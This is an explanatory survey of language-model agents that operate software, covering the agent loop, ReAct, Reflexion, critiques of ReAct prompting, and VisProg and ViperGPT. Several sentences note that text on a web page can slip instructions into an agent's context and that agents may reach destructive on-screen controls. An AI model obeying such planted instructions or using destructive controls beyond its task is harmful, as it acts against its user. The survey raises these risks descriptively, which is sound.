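# Language models that plan and act in software, from ViperGPT and Auto-UI to the computer-use agents of 2026

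## How a language model can operate software

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short unit (a token) at a time. Most current models also take in images. A model cannot press a button itself, so developers connect it to a second program, called the harness. The harness sends the model a description or a picture of the screen, carries out the instruction in the model's reply, and sends back the new screen. A language model running in such a loop is an agent. When it works through the windows, buttons and menus that people use (the graphical user interface, or GUI), researchers usually call it a GUI agent or a computer-use agent.

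Researchers have built these agents since 2022, first to call search engines and write short programs, and later to tap and type in phone, web and desktop applications. Aggarwal and Welleck recount in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) that two years earlier such agents often could not click precisely. By November 2026, the same models that write code and solve mathematics problems could operate a computer by writing click positions as ordinary text. These actions affect real accounts and files, so researchers also study the agents' mistakes and how outsiders can mislead them.

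Screen automation long predates language models. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) traces it back to the 1990s. Tools such as Selenium (2004, for web browsers) and Appium (2012, for phones) let programmers script a fixed series of clicks, but *UFO2* (2025) points out that moving a button or renaming a menu could silently break such a script. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a reward, offered an alternative. In *World of Bits* (2017), agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a larger suite of miniature web tasks. Learning tended to stall because rewards were rare and one wrong click could ruin a whole sequence. The method in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022)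 matched the average human score on the suite, but it needed 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work by 77 people. The tasks were also small, and *WebShop* (2022) objects that MiniWoB required no long-range decisions across several pages.

### The loop

At step t the agent has a goal g (the user's request), an observation oₜ (what the harness sends about the current screen) and a history hₜ (the earlier observations and actions). A policy π assigns a probability to every action open to the agent, and the agent draws its next action from that distribution:

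aₜ ~ π(· | g, oₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. Here the policy is the language model itself, and an action is usually a string of tokens, as Li, Jin and colleagues explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026).

Behind the screen the machine has a true state sₜ, which includes every file, setting and running process. The agent never receives it. In the notation of Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whose *Efficient GUI Agents* surveys the field, two further relations complete the picture:

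oₜ = Ω(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ)

Ω stands for whatever produces the observation, such as a screenshot routine, and T for the behaviour of the software. T is a probability distribution because the same tap can lead to different screens, for instance when a page loads slowly. This arrangement is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

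The formula includes the history because a single screenshot doesn't show how far down a page the user has scrolled, which dialogs lie under the top one, or what a half-finished text edit contains. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) uses the full history for these reasons. An agent with an incomplete history can get stuck. *AndroidWorld* (2024), by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, introduced a test environment of 116 tasks in 20 phone apps and adapted a web agent, SeeAct, to it. SeeAct recorded its past actions but not their outcomes, and it sometimes kept scrolling indefinitely.

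Keeping the full history takes a lot of computation, though, and *AgentProg* (2025) treats the growing history as the central difficulty for these agents. Some systems give the model only the last k steps. Rawles and colleagues' agent, M3A, writes a short summary after each action (what the action was meant to do, whether it worked, and what to try next) and uses these summaries as its history. Aggarwal and Welleck's harness keeps all the text but drops the ten oldest screenshots whenever there are twenty. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit, which in AndroidWorld is typically twice the number of steps a person needed.

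### Turning on dark mode

Take the goal "turn on dark mode" on an Android phone with the Settings app already open. The screens here are invented, but the format follows AndroidWorld, where the agent can receive a screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels and a list of the elements on it. The list might begin like this, with the top-left and bottom-right corners of each element at the end of the line:

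```
0  "Search settings"      clickable   (40, 300)  (1040, 420)
1  "Network & internet"   clickable   (0, 470)   (1080, 660)
2  "Battery"              clickable   (0, 660)   (1080, 850)
3  "Display"              clickable   (0, 850)   (1080, 1040)
```

Nothing on this screen mentions dark mode. The model has to infer that the setting probably sits under "Display", and it writes:

`{"action_type": "click", "index": 3}`

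The phone can't interpret this string, so the harness parses it, looks up element 3 and calculates the centre of its rectangle, (540, 945). It sends a tap at that point through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that passes commands to a real or simulated phone. The harness then waits until the elements stop moving, because an observation taken mid-animation could mislead the model at the next step.

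The second observation shows the Display menu:

```
0  "Navigate up"          clickable     (0, 130)    (150, 280)
1  "Brightness level"     clickable     (0, 470)    (1080, 660)
2  "Dark theme"           switch, off   (880, 705)  (1020, 805)
3  "Font size"            clickable     (0, 850)    (1080, 1040)
```

The history now contains the first screen and the first tap. The model has to match the user's "dark mode" to the label "Dark theme", which a script searching for the exact words would miss. It writes `{"action_type": "click", "index": 2}`, and the harness taps at (950, 755). When the next observation lists the switch as on, the model outputs `{"action_type": "status", "goal_status": "complete"}` and the loop stops. *MAPLE* (2026) shows a similar step, in which a phone agent picks element 12, a display setting, and the click goes to the element's centre.

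### What the model receives

The element list in the example comes from the accessibility tree, a structured text description of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser keeps for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree gives each element's label, position and state (clickable, scrollable, focused). On the web, an agent can also receive the page's HTML. Such text suits a model that cannot process images, and it makes targets easy to specify because each has an exact location attached.

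The main problem with text is its length. Bai and colleagues cite raw web pages of up to 800,000 tokens, most of them layout and decoration. Many systems therefore filter the page first, and one cuts more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20. Trees also often omit elements or fail to match what the screen displays, and an agent that works from the tree alone can't detect this.

Screenshots work for any software with a visual interface, and they include the colours, icons and pictures that a tree of interface elements may lack. They can also take fewer tokens. Bai and colleagues report a comparison in which text-based agents took in 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per step and a screenshot-based agent took in 1,196. But the model must find its target in the image, and the target may be tiny in professional software, where screens often exceed 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. Early systems relied on a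 separate model to find it.

Many harnesses send the model both the accessibility tree and a screenshot, often with numbered boxes from the tree drawn on the screenshot. Adding the screenshot did not always help. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, M3A completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld tasks from the tree alone and 25.4% with a numbered screenshot added. On a phone version of MiniWoB++, it completed 59.7% from the tree alone and 67.7% with the screenshot, perhaps because the trees for those pages were often incomplete. The AndroidWorld gap is weak evidence, since three runs of the tree-only agent with different random task details scored between 26.3% and 33.2%. All these figures are historical. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on AndroidWorld in its title.

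### What the model can output

Software often has an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that its developers publish for other programs to call. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a calendar to compare calling an API with working through the screen. An agent can create a meeting with one API call, whereas through the screen it has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and press a button. The call is faster and cheaper, and the software's owner can set permissions on each function separately. But an agent can call only the functions that the developers chose to expose, and makers of mobile apps often expose few. If the phone in the example offered a function for setting the theme, the agent could do the whole task in one call; otherwise, it would have to go through the Settings menu.

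Generated code is more flexible than a fixed list of calls. In *OSWorld* (2024), a test of desktop agents, the model writes Python that moves the mouse and presses keys, and it can put those commands in a loop to repeat them fifty times in one action. Three special outputs let it wait, give up or declare the task done. Code can also bypass the screen, which saves effort when the job is to rename files or process data. CoAct-1, a system that handles some subtasks through the screen and others by writing a program, averaged 10.15 steps per task, against 14.90 and 15.22 for two other agents in Bai and colleagues' survey. However, the code must be valid, and several commands may run before the model gets another observation, so if one command opens an unexpected dialog, the next may type into it by mistake.

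A model can operate almost any program with a visible interface by tapping at screen coordinates and typing, and a person can watch each action. This method is slow, and errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, finishes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also describe a security problem. Graphical interfaces are designed for human operators, so an agent may reach a privileged or destructive control simply because it is on the screen.

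In March 2025 they also rated screen control as less reliable than API calls, a judgement that now needs qualifying. Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same models the same operations through a screen and through a text API, on four tasks such as navigating a 3D scene and marking objects in a video. The scores were within four points of each other, and the models did better with the screen on two of the four tasks. But Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for the agent themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about commercial applications full of pop-ups and shifting layouts.

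### Planning, action prediction and grounding

Even the short dark-mode episode requires several abilities. Planning means choosing the steps and their order, here opening Display and then switching on the dark theme. Action prediction means choosing the next concrete action, such as a tap rather than a scroll, based on the goal, the current observation and the history. Grounding means converting a described target, such as "the Dark theme switch", into an element number or a pair of coordinates.

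An agent makes a planning error if it is asked to turn on dark mode but plans to open Display and turn the brightness down to its minimum. Even if every tap hits its target, the screen gets darker but dark mode stays off. The model makes an error of action prediction if the plan is right and the Dark theme row is in view, but it outputs a scroll that pushes the row off the screen. It makes a grounding error if it correctly chooses to tap the Dark theme switch but gives the position (950, 945), which is in the "Font size" row 190 pixels further down.

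Some systems separate the abilities. *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026) uses one prompt to have the model analyze the screen, briefly describe the action, and then write the tool call that performs it. It uses another prompt only for grounding, where the model receives a description of an element and returns a point. Other systems use one model trained to do everything in a single reply, which makes it harder to tell which ability caused a failed run.

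Real agents also make both planning and grounding errors. In AndroidWorld, M3A kept looking for a "delete all" button that a notes app did not have, when it needed to delete the notes one at a time. It also had trouble with sliders and with selecting text, where it often chose a suitable action but the wrong position. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) scores action type and grounding separately, but the results depend on the tolerances. One of its rules counts a click as correct if it falls within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded human gesture. The misplaced tap on "Font size" is off by about 8% of the screen's height, so it would count as correct.

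### Prompting and training

A developer can improve an agent by changing the prompt or the model. The prompt alone can matter a good deal. When Rawles and colleagues removed M3A's operating guidelines and step-by-step reflection but kept the same model, its success rate on AndroidWorld fell from 30.6% to 19.8%, though it did no worse on the simpler web tasks.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. A GUI agent prompted this way produces a reasoning trace zₜ and an action aₜ at each step (notation from *Beyond Success and Failure*, 2026), and the harness executes only the action. ReAct, a method from 2022, alternates written reasoning and actions in a loop.

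With in-context learning, the prompt contains a few worked examples, each giving a goal, a screen and the right action, followed by the new case. The model continues the pattern while its parameters stay fixed, so a developer can swap the examples without any training. The examples take up room in the prompt at every step.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on data from the task, which changes its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely.

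## 2022: Alternating written reasoning with actions

Until late 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. Chain-of-thought prompting let a model reason in writing but gave it no way to check facts, while agents that could act usually went from observation to action without writing out any reasoning in between. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model alternate between the two. Researchers now call the cycle of written reasoning, action and observation the ReAct loop.

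### Two forerunners

*WebGPT* (2021) had already connected a language model to a text-based web browser, which it used to gather material for answers to complicated questions. The model learned by imitating contractors' demonstrations and through reinforcement learning based on their comparisons. Yao and colleagues object that human feedback is expensive and that WebGPT had no explicit reasoning step.

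*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a different design, from the company AI21 Labs. MRKL (pronounced "miracle") surrounds the language model with expert modules, some of them neural networks and others conventional programs or databases, and routes each question to a suitable one. For example, it can send a multiplication to a calculator instead of relying on the model's arithmetic. AI21 called its own version Jurassic-X. ReAct is more concerned than MRKL with long tasks, where the right next step depends on the result of the last one.

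### Thoughts as actions

ReAct enlarges the agent's action space A, such as the commands of a game:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text. Outputs from A work as usual. When the model outputs something from L, which the paper calls a thought, nothing in the environment changes and no new information comes back. The thought only lengthens the context c, the text from which the model predicts its next output:

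cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The thought can hold a plan, a fact picked out of a long page, or a note of which steps are complete. Without it, the model has to work these out again from the raw history at every step. The model can also revise its plan after each observation, which isn't possible with a plan-then-execute program because it is written in full before any of it runs. But the observations enter the same context as the thoughts, so text on a web page can introduce instructions that the user didn't give.

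Yao and colleagues did no training for their main experiments. They showed PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples written by people who solved sample tasks and typed their thoughts alongside their actions. For question answering, the examples repeat a fixed cycle of numbered lines labelled Thought, Action and Observation. The model has three actions: `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or similar titles if there is no such page; `lookup[string]` finds the next sentence containing a phrase; and `finish[answer]` ends the task. In longer tasks, thoughts are less frequent, and the model chooses when to write one. It starts the line with "think:" and receives the reply "OK."

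### Cleaning a knife

One of the paper's traces comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent operates with typed commands. The agent must put a clean knife on a countertop in a kitchen with six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops and a sink.

The agent begins with two thoughts. One splits the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it on a countertop. The other lists likely places for a knife and proposes checking them one by one. The agent visits all nine cabinets and drawers without opening the six that are closed, and sees no knife. It finds nothing useful on countertop 1, but finds a knife on countertop 2. It writes that it has found a knife and must take it, and takes it. It writes that it must now go to the sink, goes there and cleans the knife. After a last thought about where the knife belongs, it carries the knife to countertop 1 and puts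 it down. The run takes 16 commands and five thoughts.

The same model, prompted with examples that contained no thoughts, found the knife much sooner, on its second command. It then returned to countertop 1 and tried to clean the knife in a sink it had not walked to. The game printed "Nothing happens." After that, the agent kept moving between the countertops, repeating the same failed commands, and never went to the sink.

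Yao and colleagues also tested an agent whose thoughts only restated the current goal and subgoal, in imitation of Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-planning system. The agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", but picked up the unwashed one and put it straight on the countertop. It then kept trying to put the knife down again.

### Results against reasoning, acting and training

The paper used four benchmarks. HotpotQA contains questions that require at least two Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER contains claims to label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or neither. The ALFWorld test had 134 unseen games. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, the agent must buy an item that meets a written request. The WebShop test used 500 requests.

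To make the comparison fair, Yao and colleagues built the other prompts from the ReAct examples. They removed the actions and observations for the reasoning-only prompt, and the thoughts for the acting-only prompt. The table gives percentages, and those for ALFWorld are from the best of several runs.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
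| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

Adding written thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points on the two question sets, and ReAct did worse than pure reasoning on HotpotQA. Combining ReAct with pure reasoning worked better. One combination used ReAct first and, if it failed to finish within seven steps, took a majority vote over 21 reasoning-only answers. It scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 33.4% for voting alone. All of these prompted methods remained far behind systems trained for the task.

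The gains were much larger on the interactive tasks. BUTLER, the trained ALFWorld system, had learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type, whereas each ReAct prompt contained two. ReAct's 71% success rate on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. But even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only prompt. On WebShop, human experts did better than the agent, succeeding 59.6% of the time. They looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

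One FEVER claim, that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, shows how the methods differ. The reasoning-only model affirmed the date. The acting-only model searched for the film and still answered that the evidence supported the claim. ReAct ran the same search, wrote down that the film dated from 2007, and rejected the claim.

Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from the reasoning-only prompt, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and often involved the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions in a loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed Wikipedia searches that returned nothing useful.

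### Reflexion: writing down a lesson and trying again

A ReAct agent that fails a task starts the next attempt with no record of what went wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an outer loop of repeated attempts. An actor, which can be a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator, either another model or a simple rule, scores the attempt. After a failure, a language model reads the transcript and score and writes a short lesson. The harness adds the lesson to the actor's prompt, resets the environment and starts again. The model's parameters do not change.

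For ALFWorld, a crude rule triggered a lesson if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. The prompt included only the last three lessons.

In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2, wrongly wrote that it had found a lamp there, and failed twice to use it. In its lesson, the agent recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and recommended finding the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt it went directly to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. Knowing the location helped, but the recommended order probably didn't matter, since the agent could see both objects from the same place and picked up the mug first anyway.

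The agent with lessons solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds. A ReAct agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Both agents could retry games in a world that resets, so their results aren't comparable with ReAct's 71%. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file on a real account may not get a second attempt.

Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. Here the evaluator was a set of tests that the model wrote itself. Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of the lessons and the tests separately on 50 hard problems in Rust. The plain model solved 60%. Adding only tests left the score at 60%, adding only lessons lowered it to 52%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Lessons helped only when the agent had a reasonable way of telling whether it had failed. On MBPP, another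 set of Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4. Reflexion brought no significant gain on WebShop after four rounds, and none with StarChat-beta, a weaker open model.

### Do the thoughts cause the better actions?

Yao and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that the written thoughts affect what the agent does. Removing the thoughts from otherwise identical examples lowered success on both interactive benchmarks. In a failing ALFWorld run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the agent then completed the task. The edit changed what the agent did next, though the hints may also have given it information it had not worked out.

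Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, disputed the explanation. They rewrote the worked examples in the ALFWorld prompts and left the rest of the set-up alone. In one version, all the thoughts came at the start of each example instead of between the actions. In another, empty encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step replaced the useful thoughts. A third kept the useful thoughts but took both examples from a different type of household task. An expanded version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025), by Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, added runs without any thoughts. Its success rates, in percent, are these:

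| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts at the start | Empty thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The last column shows that every model nearly stopped working when neither example matched the task, even though the household tasks share up to 80% of their actions. Wording could also matter. When "cabinet" was changed to "cupboard" in the examples, along with 35 similar swaps, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5 Instruct lost only about three points. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating close examples, and that the thoughts contributed little.

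The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. The mismatched examples still contained thoughts, so the collapse may reflect how these models used examples of any kind. Moving the thoughts to the start still left them in, so it shows only that alternation was unnecessary in a static household environment. Bhambri and colleagues note that this variation would not work where the environment changes unpredictably. Claude 3 Opus's results also fit their account badly. It completed 34 of 60 games with ReAct, 26 without thoughts and only 18 with empty ones, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered. GPT-4's results support their account most strongly, with 42 games completed without thoughts and 16 with them. Their WebShop runs provide little evidence either way, because no model exceeded 8% under any prompt.

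More recent experiments manipulate the reasoning directly. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models 400 pairs of ALFWorld actions to choose between and planted a plausible but wrong rationale before each choice. The original model followed the planted rationale 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after the paper's training method was applied. Although written reasoning could strongly influence a choice, making the trained model choose without any rationale lowered its accuracy only from 86.50% to 80.75%.

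The benefit of written reasoning varies with the task. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that removing the space for written thoughts from a system for solving abstract grid puzzles cut its success rate from 57.50% to 51.75% and its cost by 32%. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that when the thinking modes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were switched on in simulated physical tasks, scores for perception and planning rose, but success at precise alignment and navigation fell. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) found no benefit for one robot-control model, which succeeded 89.0% of the time with correct reasoning inserted, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with none. Edits to the reasoning still changed the model's gripper commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

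In ReAct, thoughts also serve as a record that stays in the context for later steps. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether this record helps by deleting all earlier reasoning from an agent's history on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and input fell by about 63%. The agent could still write new reasoning at each step, so the experiment did not test the value of the current thought.

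### From prompt to training

Yao and colleagues had already begun to teach models the loop through fine-tuning instead of prompting. They fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four methods for both models when prompted, but the best after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters outperformed every prompted version of the one with 62 billion.

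Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, without being told to. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) uses different prompts for models with and without this internal thinking. For those with it, such as Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, the harness supplies the search history and asks for the next action. Other models also need an instruction to write out their thinking first. Both kinds of model follow the same cycle of reasoning, action and observation.

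Reinforcement learning can train the whole cycle of reasoning and acting at once. Search-R1, a 2025 search agent, was trained with a template that requires it to reason each time it receives new information. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) repeated the training without that requirement, and the average score over seven question sets rose from 0.403 to 0.422. With the requirement, the model tended to produce more and more reasoning until training became unstable.

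*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) therefore trains the choice itself. At each turn the agent either writes reasoning r and then acts on it, or acts directly from the context x:

rₜ ~ π(· | xₜ), aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, rₜ)  or  aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ)

ReAct also let the model choose when to write its sparse thoughts in ALFWorld, guided only by a couple of hand-written examples. Here the model is trained to reason selectively while maintaining its performance on the task.

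## 2022 to 2023: Programs that call vision models, VisProg and ViperGPT

A ReAct agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. In late 2022 and early 2023, two research groups instead had a language model answer questions about images by writing a complete program before any part of the system had processed the image. The program then called separate vision models to analyze it.

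The usual approach was an end-to-end model, a single neural network that takes in an image and a question and outputs an answer. Surís, Menon and Vondrick object in *ViperGPT* (2023) that such a network has to see, count and reason in one pass, so nobody can check the steps separately. The network also has to learn operations, such as division, that ordinary software already performs without error.

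### Neural Module Networks

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) described an earlier attempt to separate the steps, based on the observation that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?" The system had small networks, called modules, for jobs such as recognizing dogs or classifying colors. It broke each question into its linguistic parts and connected the matching modules into a larger network for that question. The modules were all trained together.

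These networks were difficult to extend beyond narrow sets of questions. Some versions relied on hand-tuned parsers to arrange the modules, while others learned the arrangement through reinforcement learning, which was often unstable. Joint training also did not ensure that a module did the job its name suggested.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured that last problem. One of their examples is the statement "All the dogs are black", which becomes this program:

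`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The `find` module should locate every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the statement is true if both return the same number of dogs. A trained network correctly answered "false", but its `find` module missed one of the dogs because it had learned to do part of the filtering. The researchers had supplied the correct program, so the parser didn't cause the error. Training had rewarded only the final answer, not whether `find` located every dog. Subramanian and colleagues got more accurate modules by limiting the information available to `count` and by first training `find` and `filter` on labeled boxes. These changes reduced the accuracy of the final answers only slightly, but they required labels for the intermediate steps.

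### VisProg: a list of steps written by GPT-3

By 2022, developers could download good models for detecting objects, outlining them and answering simple questions about images. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system that connects such models without training anything. GPT-3 writes a program for each new instruction, using in-context learning from hand-written examples.

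One of the hand-written programs hides an actress's face behind an emoji. It detects the faces in the photo, selects the one that matches her name, covers it and returns the edited image. Each step is one line that names a module, its inputs and a variable for the output. The lines resemble Python but run only in VisProg's own interpreter. The interpreter runs them in order, calling one of 20 modules for each line and storing the result for later lines.

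The interpreter also saves a picture of each step's inputs and outputs. Users can use these pictures to find where a run went wrong and then reword the instruction, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". On image-editing tasks, rewording raised the success rate from 59.8% to 66.4%.

VisProg scored 50.5% on part of GQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps. ViLT, the model that VisProg called for its simpler sub-questions, scored 47.8% when it answered the full questions alone. But VisProg's 50.5% came from a vote over five runs, each with 24 worked examples in the prompt, and a single run scored 48.2%. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of the GQA runs and found that the most common cause of failure was an incorrect program, which affected 16% of the runs.

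### ViperGPT: ordinary Python

Surís and colleagues replaced VisProg's list of steps with unrestricted Python, which can include loops, conditions and arithmetic. They describe ViperGPT in two equations:

z = π(q) and r = φ(x, z)

Here q is the user's query, x is the image or video, z is the program and r is the result. The program generator π is Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The execution engine φ is the Python interpreter together with a set of vision and language models.

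Codex writes the program without access to the image x, so x does not appear in the first equation. The program can handle an unexpected image only if Codex has included a branch for it, such as "if there is no man in the picture, ask about the whole image". The advantage is that text in the image can't alter the program, and some later defenses against planted instructions use this property.

The prompt to Codex describes an API with two main classes. An `ImagePatch` is an image or a rectangular crop of one, along with its coordinates. A `VideoSegment` is a stretch of video that supplies its frames one at a time, each as an `ImagePatch`. For each function, the prompt includes the name, the input and output types, a short description and usually an example, but not the code that runs the vision models. Omitting that code keeps the prompt short and lets a developer replace the object detector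 without changing the prompt.

| Function | What it returns | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | A list of crops, one for each matching object | GLIP, an object detector |
| `exists` | Whether an object is present | GLIP |
| `verify_property` | Whether an object has a property, such as being blue | X-VLM, which scores how well text fits an image |
| `best_image_match`, `best_text_match` | The crop that best fits a phrase, or the phrase that best fits a crop | X-VLM |
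| `compute_depth` | The typical relative depth of a crop | MiDaS, a depth estimator |
| `simple_query` | The answer to a basic question about a crop | BLIP-2, a vision-language model |
| `llm_query` | The answer to a question of general knowledge | GPT-3 |
| `select_answer` | The best of several given answers | GPT-3 |

The programs use plain Python to count objects, sort them and compare their positions. To find the leftmost car in a photo, for instance, a program calls `find("car")`, sorts the returned crops by horizontal center and takes the first.

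### Sharing the muffins

One of the paper's pictures shows two children and eight muffins. The query asks how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. Codex writes a function with four lines:

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| `image_patch = ImagePatch(image)` | The whole picture becomes an `ImagePatch` |
| `muffin_patches = image_patch.find("muffin")` | GLIP returns 8 crops |
| `kid_patches = image_patch.find("kid")` | GLIP returns 2 crops |
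| `return str(len(muffin_patches) // len(kid_patches))` | Python calculates 8 // 2 and returns "4" |

The symbol `//` means integer division, which drops any remainder. Codex has translated "fair" into an even split, so the detector only has to recognize muffins and children.

If GLIP misses a muffin that is partly behind another, Python calculates 7 // 2 and returns "3", with no error message. If GLIP counts a child on a poster as a third child, the answer becomes 8 // 3, or 2. If it counts a bread roll as a ninth muffin, 9 // 2 still gives 4, so the answer is right even though the count is wrong. The program crashes only if GLIP finds no children, because Python can't divide by zero.

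The code is the same in every case, so a person would have to look at the crops to find any of these mistakes. ViperGPT makes that possible, which is an advantage over an end-to-end model that outputs only "3".

### Results and baselines

Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on five benchmarks. They called the system zero-shot because they did not train it on the benchmarks' images. In this table, "supervised" means that a model was trained for the task. RefCOCO scores measure how well the system's box fits the object that a phrase describes, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

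| Benchmark | Task | ViperGPT | Best earlier zero-shot method | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Locate the object that a phrase describes | 72.0 | 58.6 (ReCLIP) | 94.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | The same, without descriptions of position | 67.0 | 60.5 (ReCLIP) | 91.7 |
| GQA | Answer questions that need several steps | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2) | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA | Answer questions that need outside knowledge | 51.9 | 50.6 (Flamingo) | 58.8 |
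| NExT-QA | Answer multiple-choice questions about videos | 60.0 | – | 63.1 |

The clearest gain was on RefCOCO, where the detector GLIP scored 55.0 by itself and the programs that used it scored 17 points higher. The margins over earlier zero-shot methods were much smaller on the two sets of image questions, and supervised systems still scored higher on all five benchmarks.

One OK-VQA question asks what the real, live version of a toy does in the winter. The best end-to-end model available to the researchers output "ski". ViperGPT used BLIP-2 to identify the toy as a bear, then queried GPT-3 about what bears do in winter.

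On the hard part of NExT-QA, ViperGPT beat even the supervised models, although none of its own models had been trained on video. It scored 49.8% against 48.6% on questions about the order of events, and 56.4% against 47.8% on questions about causes. But the benchmark is a weak test of visual understanding. In *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers*, Stanic, Caelles and Tschannen (2024) gave a language model the questions and the five possible answers without the videos. The model chose correctly 53.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

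One of ViperGPT's runs illustrates the problem. The question was what a boy did after he dropped some sparkles on the floor. The program searched the video for the moment of the drop, moved to the next frame and got the caption "a child running with fire in his hands". Given this caption, GPT-3 chose the correct answer, "pick it up", although nothing in the caption indicates that the boy picked anything up. GPT-3 may have chosen what people usually do after dropping something.

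### Is the program a faithful explanation?

Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is true of the arithmetic, because the muffin program can only reach its answer by having Python divide one count by the other. In a Neural Module Network, by contrast, `count` could have learned to compensate for errors in `find`.

Subramanian and colleagues had set a stricter standard, calling a module faithful if its output matched what a person would expect from its name. ViperGPT's design doesn't ensure this for `find("muffin")`, because the function uses GLIP, a neural network whose internal steps nobody can read. Using separately trained models does remove one cause of the earlier problem, since GLIP was trained to detect objects rather than to optimize a final answer, but the accuracy of its detections still has to be measured.

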